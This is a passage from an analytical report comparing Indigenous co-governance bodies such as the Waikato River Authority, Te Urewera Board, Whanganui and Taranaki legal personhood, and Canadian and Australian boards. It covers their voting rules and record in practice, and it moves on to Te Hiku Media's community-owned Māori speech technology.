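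The strategy is deliberately hard to change. The Authority reviews it every five to ten years but can only recommend amendments. The Crown and all five iwi appointers must then agree in writing, so each of the six has a veto. Once they agree, the minister must advise the Governor-General to make the change. No minister or council can weaken the strategy alone, although Parliament could by amending the Act.

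The regional council, not the Authority, still decides applications to take water from the river or discharge waste into it. If the council holds a hearing, it and the Authority appoint equal numbers of panel members and jointly choose an independent chair. The Authority must choose its appointees from a register of accredited commissioners whom the iwi have selected. This gives the iwi influence over individual permits but not a veto, since the panel applies the ordinary planning law and the chair can side with the council's appointees.

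Waikato-Tainui also has rights beyond its seat on the Authority. Each council must have a joint management agreement with Waikato-Tainui's trust, covering monitoring, plans and permits. If they cannot agree on its terms, the minister decides them. The council and the trust jointly settle the final recommendation on a plan change, but the council makes the decision. The trust and the responsible minister or council must both approve every part of a separate river management plan, but the parts they agree on can go ahead while they dispute the rest.

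The Crown pays the Authority's reasonable running costs, and Parliament funds the members' fees. The Authority is trustee of a clean-up fund, which RNZ put at $210 million over 30 years. The Authority's members choose which projects to support, again by consensus. A member whose iwi has applied for a grant may still take part, because Parliament decided that belonging to an applicant iwi is not in itself a conflict of interest.

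### Nunavut, Gwaii Haanas and Uluru-Kata Tjuta

Under the Waikato design, neither side can outvote the other, but they may deadlock. The 1993 Nunavut Agreement between Inuit and Canada avoids deadlock by allowing either side to be outvoted. It created the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board, which sets limits on hunting in the Canadian Arctic. Inuit organisations appoint four of its nine members, the federal and territorial governments appoint four, and the federal cabinet appoints the chair from the board's nominees. Members decide by majority, and the chair votes only to break a tie.

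The decision then goes to a minister. On federal matters, such as whale hunting, the minister has 60 days to accept it or reject it with written reasons. If the minister does neither, the government must carry out the decision. After a rejection, the board reconsiders and sends a final decision, which the minister may accept, reject or vary. The minister can therefore overrule the board, but the Agreement restricts the reasons for doing so. Any limit on Inuit hunting, whether set by the board or the minister, must be necessary for conservation, for the agreed system of sharing the catch, or for public health or safety.

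The government also approves the board's annual budget and pays its costs. In one respect, though, the board is more secure than the Waikato River Authority, which New Zealand's Parliament could abolish simply by passing a statute. Canada's Parliament could not abolish the board that way, because Canada's constitution protects land claims agreements, and this one prevails over ordinary laws that conflict with it.

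The Gwaii Haanas Agreement, also from 1993, concerns the southern part of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. The Haida Nation and Canada both regarded the land as theirs. They set out their positions side by side in the text and agreed to manage the area together without first settling who owned it. Each appointed two members to the Archipelago Management Board, and each has appointed three since a later agreement added the surrounding sea. The board decides by consensus. When it cannot reach one, the proposal goes on hold and passes to the two governments, which try to agree. Canada funds the arrangement through its parks agency. In 2025, Canada recognised Haida title to the islands in a separate agreement.

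In 1985 the Australian government gave the title to Uluru-Kata Tjuta, in central Australia, to a land trust for the Anangu, the traditional owners, on the understanding that the trust would lease the land straight back as a national park for 99 years. The Director of National Parks, the federal office that holds the lease and runs the park, pays the owners rent and a share of the entry fees. Traditional owners now nominate eight of the twelve members of the park's board, which prepares the management plan with the Director. Although the Anangu have both title and a board majority, the plan needs the environment minister's approval while the lease runs, and the minister decides if the board and the Director cannot agree on it.

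### Te Urewera: a forest that owns itself

Te Urewera, a large forested area of New Zealand's North Island and the homeland of the Tūhoe people, had been a national park since 1954. Tūhoe wanted it back, but the Crown did not want to hand a national park to an iwi. Reynecke (2022) argued that legal personality allowed the parties to sidestep this stalemate over power and property. The *Te Urewera Act 2014* ended the Crown's ownership and the area's national park status, and gave the land to a new legal entity called Te Urewera. The New Zealand Government (2013) wrote that under the bill Te Urewera would "effectively own itself, in perpetuity", and compared this to a company, which the law also treats as separate from the people who act for it. Ruru (2014), in *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*, called the Act "undoubtedly legally revolutionary".

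Te Urewera Board acts for the new entity and can grant leases over the land, but it cannot sell or mortgage the land. Only Parliament can remove land from Te Urewera. For the first three years, the Tūhoe trust and government ministers appointed four members each. Since 2017 the trust has appointed six and the Minister of Conservation three, and the chair must be one of the trust's appointees.

A majority of six to three suggests that Tūhoe control the Board, but the voting rules do not allow this. Members have to strive for unanimity on eleven important matters, including the management plan and bylaws. On everything else they seek consensus, which the Act defines as no member formally recording a dissent. If they fail, the chair may bring in a mediator or call a vote. A proposal then needs at least 80% of the members present and voting, including at least two of the Crown's appointees. With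 all nine voting:

80% of 9 = 7.2, so a proposal needs 8 votes

A contested proposal needs eight of the board's nine votes, so the six Tūhoe appointees need support from two of the three Crown appointees. Any two members can block a proposal, whoever appointed them. This was also true of the original board of eight, where a contested proposal needed seven votes. The extra Tūhoe seats therefore changed the balance of discussion more than the power to win a vote. Unlike the appointers on the Waikato, each side can dismiss its own appointees at will, which gives a minister some hold over how the Crown's members vote.

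When its members agree, the Board can do much more than the Waikato River Authority. It approves the management plan without a minister's signature. Hunting, farming or cutting plants in Te Urewera requires a permit from the Board, and running a business there requires a concession. If a mining company wants access to the land, the Board takes the role a minister would have elsewhere.

The Board's authority has limits. The Minister of Conservation must approve bylaws and, after consulting the Board, decides whether to introduce organisms that control pests. The public keeps freedom of entry, subject to conditions for safety or conservation. Parliament also left the powers of local councils and fishing regulators in place, so a Board permit does not replace any other permit a business needs.

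The Board also has limited control over funding. The Tūhoe trust and the Department of Conservation fund the Board's own budget equally unless they agree otherwise. They also manage the forest day to day, under an annual plan that must follow the Board's priorities as far as practicable, but each decides alone how much money to put into that work. The Board can make pest control its first priority, for example, but cannot make either of them pay for it. Parliament did require an independent review of both the funding and the voting rule after five years.

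### The Whanganui River: two representatives and a strategy group

Parliament granted legal personhood again in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, this time to Te Awa Tupua, the Whanganui River as a single living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries, bed and spiritual elements. Two people jointly hold the office of Te Pou Tupua and act in the river's name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown nominates the other. Both must act in the river's interests, and the Act gives neither a casting vote. Removing either of them requires both nominators to agree, so the Crown cannot remove its own nominee alone before the three-year term ends.

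A much larger group, Te Kōpuka, writes a strategy for the river. It has up to 17 members:

| Appointed by or for | Seats |
|---|---|
| The Whanganui iwi trust | 1 |
| Iwi with interests in the river | Up to 5 |
| Local councils | Up to 4 |
| Department of Conservation | 1 |
| Fish and Game Council | 1 |
| Genesis Energy, an electricity company | 1 |
| Environmental, tourism, recreational and farming or other primary industry interests | 1 each |

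Te Kōpuka seeks consensus but, if that is impracticable, can decide by a 75% majority of those voting. With 17 members voting, a proposal needs 13 votes. Iwi appointees can hold at most six seats, so they would need seven other members' votes to pass a proposal, but any five of them could block one. The electricity company and the councils could together block a proposal in the same way.

No minister has to approve the group's strategy. Councils and other officials must have particular regard to it, but may adopt as much or as little of it as they choose. This is the most important difference from the Waikato, where the strategy prevails over conflicting policies. The river's legal status and its four official values carry somewhat more weight. Councils must "recognise and provide for" them when writing plans, though they need only have particular regard to them when deciding on individual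 permits. In both cases officials must explain in writing how they met the duty, but they keep their discretion over the outcome.

The grant of title is also limited. Parliament transferred to Te Awa Tupua the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned, and prohibited their sale. The transfer excluded the water, the privately owned parts of the bed, and existing structures. Where the bed had been part of a national park or reserve, Parliament restored that status immediately after the transfer, and the powers that come with it continue to apply in place of Te Pou Tupua's powers as landowner.

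A company that wants to lay a pipe along the riverbed and draw water through it may need Te Pou Tupua's consent for the pipe, but not for taking the water or discharging waste into the river. The council decides whether to allow the taking and the discharge, and may treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party. Even if Te Pou Tupua agrees to the application, the council must still consider the effects on the river. Permits that existed before the settlement continue as before.

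The Whanganui and Waikato arrangements differ in a similar way on hearing panels. For Whanganui cases, the iwi can nominate people to a register of qualified commissioners. The authority appointing a panel must consider the register and consult Te Pou Tupua, but it does not have to choose anyone from the register. On the Waikato, half the panel's ordinary members must come from the iwi's register.

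Te Pou Tupua has firmer control over the river's name. Nobody may trade under the name Te Awa Tupua, or one misleadingly similar, without Te Pou Tupua's written permission, and it can ask a court to stop a company that does. This power applies to private businesses without a council in between, and it covers the name, which an outsider can copy without touching the river.

Parliament left the amount of the Crown's contribution to be set in the deed of settlement. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* lists $80 million in redress, $1 million towards the legal framework and a $30 million fund for the river's health. Te Pou Tupua makes the final decisions about grants, after advice from a small group appointed by iwi and councils. The regional council provides administrative support for Te Kōpuka.

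### Taranaki Maunga

Taranaki Maunga is a volcano in the west of the North Island and an ancestor to the eight iwi around it. The Crown confiscated it in 1865. A 1978 Act vested the mountain in a Māori trust board, which immediately returned it to the nation as a gift. The New Zealand Government's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Deed Summary* (2023) lists the repeal of that Act as the first element of the new arrangement. Parliament replaced it with *Te Ture Whakatupua mō Te Kāhui Tupua 2025/Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act*, which made the mountain and its neighbouring peaks a legal person, Te Kāhui Tupua.

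A body called Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi represents the mountain. The iwi and the Crown appoint equal numbers of members, according to an abstract of the Act from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Conservation minister Potaka filled the Crown's four seats for terms ending in March 2028 (*Appointments to Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi*, 2025). One of the four is Hemi Sundgren, a name that also appears among the iwi's signatories to the 2023 deed. The number of seats each side fills does not always show whose views the members hold.

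Unlike Te Urewera, the land remains a national park. The Department of Conservation still runs it from day to day, and the conservation minister governs it in partnership with Te Tōpuni Ngārahu, a group of eight iwi representatives (1News, 2025). Both consider direction from Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi, which develops the management plan. Separate bodies therefore speak for the mountain and govern the park, whereas Te Urewera Board does both jobs.

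Parliament also specified that the Taranaki settlement does not limit private property, affect rights in water or wildlife, or change how other laws apply, except where the Act expressly provides otherwise. It also does not limit the iwi's rights and responsibilities under tikanga, extinguish customary title, or diminish the role of any single iwi. In exchange for the redress, courts and tribunals may no longer inquire into whether it was adequate, though they may still interpret and enforce the settlement.

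### What legal personhood adds

Te Urewera, the Whanganui River and Taranaki Maunga are in much the same legal position as a company, which is a familiar and long-established kind of legal person. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and it continues when its directors change, but it still needs a permit to build a factory.

Legal personhood let the negotiators vest title in the place itself when neither side would accept the other as owner. It also created a representative with a duty to that place. Te Pou Tupua can take part in a planning case on behalf of the Whanganui River without first finding someone whom the proposal would harm. Because a legal person has liabilities as well as rights, Parliament kept the Crown responsible for old contamination and existing structures on the part of the riverbed it transferred.

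Existing regulators kept most of their powers. Councils still issue water permits on the Whanganui, the conservation department still runs the park at Taranaki, and private owners keep what they owned. For this reason, Reynecke calls the Whanganui framework "instrumentally hollow" and considers the underlying conflict over sovereignty unresolved. The Whanganui Act supports much of that criticism, since the river's representatives cannot refuse a water permit and councils can depart from its strategy. The criticism fits Te Urewera less well, because its Board grants and refuses permits and the main restraint on the Tūhoe majority is the voting rule.

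A river settlement can have legal force without making the river a legal person. Parliament acknowledged that Waikato-Tainui regard the Waikato River as an ancestor and a single indivisible being, but did not grant it personhood. Yet the strategy for the Waikato binds councils more tightly than anything in the Whanganui Act. A people may still value legal personhood for its own sake, whatever powers come with it.

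### Seats, vetoes, overriding rules and title

The table sets out the main features of each body. In every New Zealand case, Parliament could also change the arrangement by statute.

| Body | Seats | If members disagree | Main power | Title | Who can overrule or disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waikato River Authority | 5 iwi, 5 Crown | Minister and iwi nominee seek a solution; otherwise no change | Strategy that prevails over national policy statements | River not transferred | No minister or council, on the strategy; hearing panels decide permits |
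| Nunavut Wildlife Management Board | 4 Inuit, 4 government, 1 chair | Majority vote | Hunting limits | Not held by the board | Minister, for limited reasons |
| Archipelago Management Board | Equal Haida and Canadian | Proposal goes on hold and to both governments | Joint decisions on managing the area | Disputed when the board began | The two governments |
| Uluru-Kata Tjuta board | 8 of 12 nominated by traditional owners | Minister settles disputes with the Director over the plan | Prepares the plan with the Director | Aboriginal land trust, with a 99-year lease to the state | Minister, on the plan |
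| Te Urewera Board | 6 Tūhoe, 3 Crown | 80% vote, with at least 2 Crown appointees | Management plan, permits and concessions | Te Urewera itself | Minister, on bylaws |
| Te Pou Tupua (Whanganui) | 1 iwi, 1 Crown | No casting vote | Acts as landowner for parts of the bed | Te Awa Tupua, for former Crown parts of the bed | Councils, on water |
| Te Kōpuka (Whanganui) | Up to 17, with up to 6 from iwi | 75% vote | Strategy that officials must consider | None | Councils may depart from the strategy |
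| Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi (Taranaki) | 4 iwi, 4 Crown | Neither side has a majority | Develops the park's management plan | Te Kāhui Tupua, for park land vested in it | Minister and iwi group govern the park |

Settlements often grant several of these powers together, so they are easy to confuse. A seat on a board guarantees that a people will hear about a proposal and can argue against it. Their power over the outcome depends on the voting rule, and a majority of seats can give them little more than a large minority would. Tūhoe, for example, appoint two-thirds of their board but need Crown votes to win a contested decision.

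A veto is stronger, but it applies only to decisions that come before the board. The Haida could stop a new proposal for Gwaii Haanas by withholding agreement. The Whanganui River has no comparable protection against permits that a council granted before the settlement.

A rule that overrides other rules applies even when no one from the community is present. A council planner on the Waikato has to follow the Vision and Strategy even in a month when the Authority does not meet. This makes an overriding rule the most far-reaching power in the table, and probably the hardest to obtain, because ministers who agree to it give up some of their own authority. Title, by contrast, mainly settles who cannot sell the land and who collects the rent, as at Uluru, which the Anangu own but a federal official runs.

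The overriding rule depends on a public body that can already enforce it. It works on the Waikato because councils already decided who could take water or discharge waste, and had staff and courts to back them. Parliament only had to tell those councils which document to follow. A community seeking the same power over something that no public body licenses, often the case with language models, would first need someone with the authority to enforce the rule.

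## How shared boards and guardians have worked in practice

The Waikato River Authority has the strongest written instrument of the New Zealand bodies, a strategy that overrides national policy. But councils still had to turn that strategy into rules for farms and factories, and they had not finished sixteen years after Parliament passed the settlement. Researchers have studied shared boards through reviews, interviews, long fieldwork and statistical comparisons of dozens of fisheries. No one has randomly assigned boards to some rivers and not others, so the evidence is stronger on how boards operate than on what would have happened without them.

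### From a broad strategy to four contaminants

The Crown and the five river iwi began a joint review of the Waikato arrangements in 2016 and finished it by 2017. Each iwi wrote its own report, and independent consultants wrote others. The review covered the Authority, its clean-up fund, the Vision and Strategy (*Te Ture Whaimana* in Māori), and the 2012 extension of the arrangements to the Waipā, the Waikato's largest tributary.

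The reviewers thought the Authority was generally working well. Iwi and councils had made good progress on their joint management agreements, but other powers, such as making certain regulations, were too new to assess. Some participants wanted the Authority to lead more, including on permit decisions. The reviewers concluded that councils and ministries needed to learn more about the arrangements and build the capacity to carry them out. Because the parties were largely reviewing their own work, these findings are more useful for judging the process than the state of the river.

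The regional council's main attempt to carry out the Vision and Strategy was Plan Change 1 (PC1), a set of rules for farming and other land use in the two catchments. The Vision and Strategy covers the health of the whole river, the use of mātauranga, and the iwi's economic, social, cultural and spiritual relationships with the water. PC1 concentrated on four contaminants: nitrogen, phosphorus, sediment and the bacterium *E. coli*.

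The council focused on these four because it had identified them as the most harmful, and because it has clear legal powers over farm runoff but none over a spiritual relationship. This left nobody clearly responsible for the other objectives. The clean-up fund has addressed some of them by paying for projects that strengthen iwi connections with the river, as well as for planting and erosion control. PC1 also gained a clause on cultural matters in farm plans. The Environment Court's *Decision [2026] NZEnvC 130* (2026) accepted the clause but required the council to clarify how farmers would apply it.

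PC1 took far longer than planned. The council started work in 2012 and published its proposal in 2016. In 2020 opponents and supporters lodged 24 appeals on more than 1,000 points, according to RMLA's *Final Environment Court decision issued on Waikato Regional Council Plan Change 1* (2026). The appellants included the dairy company Fonterra, the lobby group Federated Farmers, several district councils, the river iwi and the Waikato River Authority. The Authority was therefore one litigant among many in a dispute over the plan meant to carry out its own strategy. Meanwhile, Parliament and ministers changed the planning law and its regulations about ten times, and each change meant rewriting parts of PC1.

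The court largely upheld the plan in June 2026 and ordered 20 changes. It treated PC1 as the first stage of an 80-year programme that must make reasonable progress within ten years, while giving farmers time to adapt. In Waikato-Tainui's *River Iwi Welcome Landmark Decision* (2026), the five iwi called the ruling a critical step in making the Vision and Strategy enforceable. Evelyn Forrest, who chairs the Te Arawa River Iwi Trust, was more guarded in Te Ao Māori News' *River iwi celebrate landmark victory* (2026), saying the river's health had continued to suffer during the litigation.

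The process was also expensive. Waikato Regional Council's *Council responds to Government’s RMA announcement* (2026) puts the cost to ratepayers at almost $30 million. The government is contributing $220 million over 30 years to the river's restoration, which averages out as follows:

$220 million ÷ 30 years = about $7.3 million a year

Writing and defending a single plan therefore cost about as much as four years of that contribution.

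The river is still in poor condition. Harley (2026) reports in *Along the Waikato* that nitrogen levels and bacterial contamination are getting worse in parts of the catchment. In the same article, Donna Flavell, the chief executive of Waikato-Tainui, says that koi carp, an introduced fish, make up 80% of the river's biomass, and that the iwi now carries eels around the hydroelectric dams by hand. Despite its legal strength, the Authority has not yet made the river healthy. This does not prove that it has failed, because the main rules against farm pollution were still in court and nobody knows how the river would have fared without the planting and fencing.

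### Who takes part, and who does the work

Some Māori critics and researchers object to the form of the Authority more than to its results. Marama Muru-Lanning, an anthropologist, and Meg Parsons, a geographer, have both questioned its reliance on a Western model of governance, in which appointed representatives sit on a board and make formal decisions for everyone else. Many Māori find this way of dealing with a river foreign and hard to take part in. Parsons and colleagues also recorded complaints from iwi and hapū members who work as kaitiaki or on restoration projects along the Waipā. Some said they had no part in higher-level decisions, and some said they had not benefited directly from the clean-up fund.

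Heather Paterson-Shallard and colleagues (2020) found similar unease about the restoration strategy that guides the fund's grants. Some Māori disliked ranking projects by cost and benefit and wanted individual projects to draw more on mātauranga.

Even so, iwi authority has grown considerably since 2010. Iwi and Crown appointees now decide on the strategy and the fund as equals, and the settlement statutes express each people's relationship with its river. The Maniapoto Act, for example, refers to Waiwaia, a supernatural guardian of the Waipā. The regional council has also begun to behave like a Treaty partner, although the Crown is formally that partner. Waikato Regional Council's *Waiora Co Governance Committee Agenda* (2026) describes a committee that makes joint decisions on the council's freshwater policy review and normally continues from one council term to the next. Newshub reported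 that Rahui Papa, a Waikato iwi leader, has praised the Authority as a model because several agencies can make decisions together.

Fisher and Parsons (2020) assessed the Waipā favourably in *River Co-governance and Co-management in Aotearoa New Zealand*, seeing "great potential" for transforming river management. They drew partly on interviews with iwi representatives between 2017 and 2020. Parsons contributed both to this assessment and to the criticism from local guardians. The two are compatible because an iwi's central organisation can gain authority while the people who look after a particular stretch of river notice little change. Interviews with representatives alone would tend to miss this difference.

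Much of the difficulty comes from a shortage of people and money. The same few iwi staff often write management plans, negotiate separate agreements with councils and run restoration projects. Councils have taken on duties that arguably belong to the Crown, and many of their staff have little experience of working with Māori. As a result, some powers have gone almost unused. The Resource Management Act allowed councils to transfer functions to iwi outright, but they have done so only once, when Ngāti Tūwharetoa took over some water monitoring.

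The first full review of the Vision and Strategy was due in 2025 and is still unfinished. Waikato Regional Council's *Te Ture Whaimana o te Awa o Waikato* (2026) reports on its progress. The review team read 54 documents, collected more than 400 outcomes that iwi want for the river, and examined cases such as a wastewater plant, an expressway and a large water permit. In these cases, the strategy worked best where relationships were strong and particular people championed it. Many officials regarded it as something for iwi to deal with. Some people working for the river iwi felt burnt out by the effort of keeping attention on it, and some participants thought it lacked enforcement power.

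That last complaint is surprising, because the document overrides national policy. It probably arises because the document's objectives are broad. A planner who has to make the river swimmable one day can still disagree with an iwi about how much nitrogen a particular farm may lose this year. The Authority can add targets and methods under the settlement Acts, and the review team is drafting some. In May 2026 it expected to publish a proposed revision in December and to start hearings in January 2027. The Crown and all five iwi would then have to agree to any change.

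There is less evidence about guardians who act for a legal person, because the oldest of these guardianships are little more than a decade old. On the Whanganui River, Miriama Cribb and colleagues found that the working arrangements between iwi, councils and other groups made an iwi-led approach possible. Several scholars of the Whanganui settlement consider these working arrangements more important than the river's legal personhood, which gets most of the international attention.

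### Northern Canada: influence or assimilation?

Canada's northern boards are older, and two scholars who know them well have reached quite different conclusions about them. Graham White, a political scientist, studied boards created by land claims agreements across the three northern territories. These boards regulate wildlife, land use or development, and most send their decisions or recommendations to a minister. White's *Indigenous Empowerment through Co-management* (2020) draws on interviews, documents and observation of meetings.

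White found that ministers rarely rejected or altered the boards' decisions. Many government nominees were themselves Indigenous, which gave Indigenous people more weight than the formal division of seats suggests. White concluded that the boards give Indigenous peoples extensive influence over decisions about land and wildlife, though not full control.

However, a low rejection rate can have more than one explanation. Ministers may defer to a board because they respect it or because overruling it would hurt them politically. Board members may also learn which proposals a minister will refuse and stop making them. Counting rejections can't distinguish between these explanations, so White's argument has to depend heavily on interviews and case studies.

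In the 1990s, the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy lived for long periods in Burwash Landing, a small Yukon village that is home to the Kluane First Nation. He followed a committee set up in response to a decline in Dall sheep, whose members included Kluane people, government biologists and hunting outfitters. Nadasdy described the committee's work in several articles and in *Hunters and Bureaucrats* (2003).

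One dispute concerned full-curl rams, the mature males that hunting rules allowed people to shoot. Kluane elders objected that younger sheep learn from these rams, so killing them harms the herd in ways that population counts don't measure. Existing hunting rules and outfitters' businesses depended on the full-curl limit. The biologists worked with population counts and had no way to include the elders' point in their calculations, so it had almost no effect.

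Nadasdy argues that the problem went beyond poor communication. To take part, Kluane people had to attend meetings, write reports and talk about sheep in the language of wildlife biology. Officials treated their knowledge as data to extract and add to a scientific model, and dropped whatever did not fit. Hunters who sat on committees also spent less time on the land, where that knowledge comes from. On this view, a board with Indigenous members can reach consensus and still extend the state's way of managing animals into Indigenous life.

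The disagreement arises partly because the accounts describe different bodies. The sheep committee was advisory, and the Kluane First Nation did not sign its own land claims agreement until 2003. The elders might have had more influence on a board whose decisions a minister could reject only by giving reasons. Nadasdy's evidence also comes mainly from one community, though his long fieldwork there revealed exchanges that a board's records would barely show.

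White and Nadasdy disagree less about the form of the boards. White had already acknowledged in a 2006 article that they follow Euro-Canadian administrative practices and struggle to use traditional knowledge. How much this matters depends on what a people wants from a board. A people that mainly wants to hunt more whales or stop a mine may gain a great deal from a board that works like a government office, but the same board may do very little for a people that wants officials to treat animals as Kluane elders do. White's measure suits the first aim and Nadasdy's suits the second, and neither invalidates the other.

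Funding has been a problem in Canada too. Nunavut Tunngavik, which represents Inuit under the Nunavut Agreement, sued the federal government in 2006 for failing to meet many of its obligations, including its obligation to fund the boards adequately. The government settled in 2015 for about $255 million. Constitutional protection had kept the boards in existence, but Inuit needed nine years of litigation to resolve the dispute over funding.

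### What comparisons of fisheries add

Case studies cannot show which conditions matter most, because each case differs from the others in many ways. Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo tried to solve this problem in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011). They scored 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries on their ecological, social and economic results, then looked for the conditions that best predicted a high score.

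Strong local leadership mattered most, meaning a respected, motivated person with a personal commitment to the fishery. Quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas where nobody may fish came next. Enforcement, long-term management policies and the biology of the species mattered less. Leadership was also important on the Waikato, where implementation depended on a few champions. This dependence is a weakness, since a champion can retire or burn out.

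*Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems* (Joshua Cinner and colleagues, 2012) examined 42 co-management arrangements on coral reefs in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. Most arrangements met their social and ecological goals, but wealthier fishers tended to gain more. The rules and structure of an arrangement strongly influenced whether people complied and whether they thought their livelihoods had improved, but had little effect on the reef's condition. Overfishing depended more on access to markets and on how heavily people relied on fishing.

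| Study | Cases | What predicted good results | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 130 fisheries in 44 countries | Leadership, quotas, social cohesion, protected areas | Relied largely on documented cases |
| Cinner and colleagues | 42 reef arrangements in 5 countries | Institutional design for compliance and livelihoods; markets and dependence for overfishing | Arrangements not assigned at random |

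Both studies face the problem of selection. Researchers can include only the arrangements they can find, and successful ones are easier to find. Suppose that 100 fisheries adopt co-management and 60 succeed. If researchers learn about 80% of the successes but only 30% of the failures, they will have 48 successes and 12 failures in their sample:

48 ÷ (48 + 12) = 80%

The sample would suggest a success rate of 80% when the true rate was 60%. Governments also tend to share authority with communities that are already well organised, and those communities might have managed their fish well anyway. Leadership is also hard to judge, because observers who know that a fishery recovered may be more inclined to call the person in charge a strong leader.

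These results suggest that cohesive communities with committed leaders and clear shares of the catch tend to do well under co-management, but setting up a board won't necessarily create those conditions. The reef findings also help explain the Waikato, where a carefully designed board shares a catchment with a very large dairy industry. Most fisheries in these samples did not arise from Indigenous settlements, so they are of little help in judging whether a shared board satisfies a people's claim to authority.

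### Co-governance in New Zealand politics since 2023

Shared boards in New Zealand have lost political support since the 2023 election. National, ACT and New Zealand First formed a coalition that November and agreed to remove co-governance from public services. In February 2024 Parliament repealed the previous government's water reforms, under which iwi and councils would have had equal numbers on the groups overseeing new water companies. It also voted to abolish the Māori Health Authority. But the rest of Parliament rejected ACT's bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty, defeating it by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025.

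The coalition treated settlements differently. In January 2025, while the government was dismantling other shared bodies, Parliament unanimously approved the Taranaki Maunga settlement, which created a new one. Ministers can defend the difference by arguing that a settlement compensates a people for a specific wrong, whereas the water reforms were general policy. The difference matters to anyone designing a shared body, because a board set up as ordinary policy lasted only until the next change of government.

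A settlement can still lose force when the laws around it change. The Waikato settlement works through the Resource Management Act, which Parliament voted to replace in September 2026. The new system, due to operate by 2030, will replace more than 100 planning documents with 17 regional plans, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026). For now, councils continue to process permits under the old Act (New Zealand Government, *New planning laws receive Royal assent*, 2026).

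Ministers promised to uphold Treaty settlements in the new planning system. They also supported providing for Māori interests through a general goal and participation in plan-making, without a broad Treaty clause (New Zealand Government, *Better planning for growth and environment*, 2026). Forrest objected in June that the bills gave the Vision and Strategy less recognition and protection than Parliament had intended in 2010. In July, ministers said they would use an amendment to spell out their obligations under some settlements.

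They were less accommodating about agreements outside settlements. Since 2017, iwi and councils had been able to sign a Mana Whakahono ā Rohe, an agreement on how an iwi takes part in local planning. Eight existed when ministers introduced the planning bills in late 2025. The original bills would have carried over existing agreements but let nobody start a new one after a deadline. Councils and iwi agreed or initiated several dozen more before that deadline, and the Cabinet responded by deciding that none would carry over. Councils may sign narrower agreements instead. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Te Pāti Māori Condemns Move to Scrap Mana Whakahono ā Rohe Agreements* that Te Pāti Māori, a Māori political party, saw the decision as a serious erosion of Treaty-based partnership.

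In August 2026, ten weeks after the Environment Court's final decision, ministers announced in the New Zealand Government's *Certainty for Waikato and Manawatū-Whanganui farmers* (2026) that they would stop the more restrictive parts of PC1 from applying during the move to the new system. According to DairyNZ's *Waikato update on Plan Change 1* (2026), farmers would not have to prepare a PC1 farm plan or apply for a PC1 farming permit before the end of 2032 under the proposal. Existing minimum standards would stay in force, as would controls on converting more than 4.1 hectares to another use.

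The farmers had a reasonable case, because they would have had to prepare plans and seek permits under a law that was about to be repealed, and might then have had to do it again. More than 400 farmers around the Whangamarino wetland would have needed a permit to continue what they were already doing, according to Federated Farmers' *Government steps in to pause Waikato Plan Change 1* (2026). But Tipa Mahuta of Waikato-Tainui warned that the delay could sacrifice years of restoration work, according to Tukaki's *Waikato Awa Can't Wait* (2026). The regional council complained that ministers had talked to several parties but had not sought its advice.

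The council's chief executive, Chris McLay, said the announcement did not alter the significance of the Vision and Strategy. Ministers left the strategy's text unchanged, but the announcement would delay its effect on farms. If the new date holds, the main farm-planning and permit requirements will begin 22 years after Parliament gave the strategy legal force. Ministers also proposed that the first plan under the new system should have only "particular regard" to PC1, the same weak duty that Whanganui councils have towards their river strategy.

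The settlement therefore did little to protect the strategy from a government that could change the planning law around it. A community that negotiates an overriding rule for a river or a language model would need to ask who can change the surrounding law.

The November 2026 election left New Zealand's direction uncertain. The three coalition parties won 65 of the 130 seats in Parliament, one short of a majority, in the final count on 27 November (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, too few to govern even with the centrist Opportunity party's seven. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needed Opportunity's support to stay in office, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), and the country would have to vote again if the parties could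 not reach a deal. Any early change to the new planning laws would therefore probably have to come from Opportunity's negotiations with the parties that passed them.

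## Te Hiku Media: a speech system owned by five iwi

When a community shares a board with the Crown, the Crown can still change the surrounding law. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the Far North of New Zealand, chose not to share authority over its speech technology. It gathered its own recordings, trained a speech recogniser for te reo Māori on its own computer, and wrote its own terms for using the result. It has needed a good deal of public money to do this.

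Te Hiku began broadcasting from Kaitaia in December 1990, when the state started funding iwi radio stations. It belongs collectively to five iwi (Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu), which are represented by trustees. Te Hiku Media's own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), traces its move into technology to a meeting of elders and other native speakers in May 2013. They passed two resolutions, which the organisation sums up as a vision of living language handed down between generations and a mission to spread the Māori particular to the Far North. About 84% of the five iwi's members live elsewhere, so local radio could not reach most of them.

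### From old tapes to 200,000 sentences

By 2022 the archive held about 1,600 older recordings on video and cassette tapes and some 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio collected since late 2014, according to a count by Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer. One recording is of chief executive Peter-Lucas Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century and whose speech shows almost no colonial influence. The local iwi gave Jones permission to digitise the collection (Pulitzer Center, *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, 2022).

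Jones and Mahelona then decided against putting the archive on Facebook or YouTube because the platforms' terms would have let the companies use the recordings for their own purposes. Google's terms, for example, allow it to make derivative works from uploaded material, which Te Hiku believes could cover training models. Te Hiku built its own platform instead and launched it in 2014. It had no plans for speech recognition when it made this choice, but the choice kept the only convenient copy of the archive in Kaitaia.

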